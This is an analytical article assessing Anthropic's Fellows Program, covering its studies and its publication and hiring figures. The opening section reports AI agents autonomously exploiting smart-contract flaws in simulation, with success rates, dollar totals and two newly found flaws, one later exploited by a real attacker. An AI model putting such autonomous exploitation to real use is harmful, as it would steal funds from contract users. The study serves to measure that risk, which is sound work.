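Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts, for a simulated total of $550.1 million. But the models could have learned about the older thefts from their training data, so the researchers based their main figure on thefts after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of those contracts, or 56 percent, for a simulated total of $4.6 million, counting only the largest amount any of the three took from each contract.

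Two contracts account for 92 percent of that sum, and the other 17 come to less than $400,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how much money was available to steal from those two, as does the researchers' estimate that the models' takings doubled every 1.3 months. The success rate is more reliable, though the agents had an easier task than a thief starting from scratch, because someone had already exploited every contract on the list.

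The researchers removed that advantage by running Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218 before paying anyone to set up the system. Anthropic's claim that profitable autonomous exploitation is feasible therefore holds by a very small margin. But an actual attacker used one of the flaws to steal about $1,000 four days after its discovery.

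The margin has probably grown since then. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "a step-change over previous frontier models". Xiao is one of the post's five authors, so at least one of the two fellows kept working with Anthropic's security researchers.

### Judging research proposals

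*TASTE* (2026), by fellow Hasan Baig and Anthropic's Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, examines whether AI models can tell which safety research ideas are worth pursuing. AI will need this judgment if it is to take over safety research, but the judgment is hard to test because no one knows the right answers. Baig and colleagues used the opinions of experienced researchers instead.

The study started with 93 project proposals written for the program's late 2025 and early 2026 cohorts. The proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so fellows could also choose ideas from outside Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals and wrote 135 new proposals in response to those questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised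 their scores.

At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that a researcher still felt strongly about after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one such researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77 percent of the time.

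The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues call this narrowly above chance, but it may be no better than chance, because if 19 models all guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would be about 60 percent. Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, which is a sign of real ability. It was also the only model that improved with longer reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

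The gap between humans and models is harder to interpret. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the test includes only pairs on which a human had a strong preference. It also measures agreement with ten people, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. The models clearly gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

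Models do much better at safety research when a benchmark can score the result. In another study from the program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial on the program itself. In December 2025 they secretly entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for projects to pitch to the January 2026 cohort. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team had picked the two from 40 candidates, so the result shows that a model can produce an average pitch with human help. It may also reflect how little time the selectors had for each proposal.

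### Learning to program with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. Judy Shen was the fellow, and Alex Tamkin is on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic uses the study as an example for the economics and policy track, although they finished it before that track opened.

The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a complete and correct solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

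The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 percent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check code written by an AI. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

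Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four people who let it write all the code finished fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven people asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

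The main comparison is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random and registered their plan in advance. In early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

Still, the study used only one library, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it provides little evidence about what people remember months later. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The paper does not show that AI makes people slower, and the assistant used in the study was already old when the paper appeared. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test any.

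A later experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, with 69 students, researchers and developers, also found lower understanding with AI. AI more than doubled the median share of a task that people completed, but the median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 percent, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026).

Anthropic published its own summary of Shen and Tamkin's result, even though the result is awkward for a company that sells coding assistants. This is mildly reassuring about whether economics fellows can publish unwelcome findings, although the experiment used a competitor's assistant.

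### Publication rates

Anthropic has given several figures for how many fellows publish and how many it hires.

| Date | Source | Publications | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | X post, reported by Blockchain.News | 80% of the first cohort | 40% of the first cohort joined |
| January 9, 2026 | Anthropic job posting | over 80% produced papers in "previous cohorts" | over 40% received an offer |
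| March 2026 | Anthropic program page | over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | more than 40% of the first cohort joined |
| May 23, 2026 | Anthropic job posting | over 80% produced papers in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received an offer |
| November 21, 2026 | Anthropic program page | over 65% have published work | over 35% joined to work on AI safety |

The March and November figures come from the same web page, which Anthropic rewrote, so a link to it in an article from the spring now leads to different numbers.

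The figure of over 80 percent for fellows who publish almost certainly describes the first cohort alone, so the later figure of 65 percent may not show a real decline. Anthropic attributed the first figure to "previous cohorts" in January 2026, when only one cohort had finished. That wording was misleading, and Anthropic had corrected it by April 11. If the first cohort had 10 to 15 members, as planned, "over 80 percent" means between 9 and 13 people.

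The two figures also measure different things. A paper may go unpublished, and published work may be a blog post or a tool. Newer fellows have had less time to finish and publish work. Research often comes out months after a project ends, and their projects lasted four months, compared with six for the first cohort.

It is also unclear whom the 65 percent covers. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part, so if it covers all of them, more than 130 have published. If the first two rounds had fewer than 50 fellows between them, as planned, more than 80 of those 130 started in May 2026 or later. That is hard to believe, since the September cohort was only about halfway through. Anthropic probably left out current fellows, or its early cohorts were larger than planned.

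It isn't always clear who counts as a fellow. Xiao and colleagues credit both the Fellows Program and MATS and write that MATS hosted the two main authors, so both programs could fairly count the study as their own. Anthropic also credits a fellow with a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks, which became part of the safeguards on its models. It dates that work to a year before the smart-contract study, around December 2024, when the program had only just opened for applications.

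### Hiring rates

The hiring figures do not show a clear decline either. People can turn down offers, so if 35 percent of fellows joined, the share who received offers was probably higher and could still be 40 percent. Anthropic gave the share of fellows who received offers as "over 40%" in its January posting, and the share hired as "more than 40%" on its program page in March. Either nearly everyone accepted or Anthropic did not distinguish carefully between offers and hires.

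The range of 25 to 50 percent probably reflects variation between cohorts, since Anthropic wrote that it applied to "previous cohorts", and it is consistent with all the other figures. In cohorts this small, a few decisions can change the rate substantially. If the first cohort was as large as planned, "over 40 percent" of it would be five to seven people.

The latest figure is also narrower than the earlier ones because it counts only people who joined Anthropic "to work full-time on AI safety". Read literally, this excludes a fellow hired to make Claude more capable, whom the March figure would have included. The program page already gave the figure of over 35 percent in early July, when only the first two rounds could have finished. If those rounds were their planned size, that would be about 15 to 17 hires. Anthropic may not have updated the figure since then, although the May cohort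 should have finished in September.

The hiring rate may have dropped slightly after the first cohort, or it may not have changed. Either way, roughly one in three fellows gets a job at Anthropic, which is a lot for a program that doesn't guarantee offers.

### A way into the field or a recruitment channel

Anthropic launched the program as a way into AI safety for people who were "unsure how to pivot into the field". By that standard, the hires are a success, because someone who leaves a software job and ends up doing safety research at Anthropic has entered the field. Anthropic can also give them better models and more computing power than most employers could.

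The program also works as a long job interview. By January 2026, Anthropic was looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". That spring it removed the word "safety" from the requirement but kept the part about a full-time role. A high hiring rate is less surprising given that Anthropic selects people partly for their interest in working there.

At the 2026 rates, a US fellow costs about $125,000 in stipend and compute over four months. If 35 percent of fellows join Anthropic, that comes to about $360,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time. This would be expensive for recruitment alone, which suggests that the program has other purposes. Anthropic also gets research from the fellows it does not hire.

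The same fellow can serve both purposes, but the two purposes affect the field differently. If most fellows who stay in safety end up at Anthropic, the program does less for universities, governments and nonprofits, which also need people who can check the work of AI companies. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows find safety work at other organizations, but it doesn't name the organizations or give a number, which would show the program's effect on the field better than another hiring rate would.

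It would also help to know what fellows would have done otherwise. Xiao and Killian were already in MATS, so they had found a way into safety research without Anthropic's program. A fair test would compare how many fellows and how many applicants who narrowly missed a place were working in safety a year later. Anthropic has published no such comparison, nor the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or the results for each track.

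Some of this information is fairly easy to share. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether a test of research judgment predicts which applicants its mentors prefer. About 394 of the roughly 600 empirical research applicants who reached the third stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 cohort took the test. Anthropic also tests its applicants and must know whom it turned down, so it could publish a similar analysis without naming anyone.
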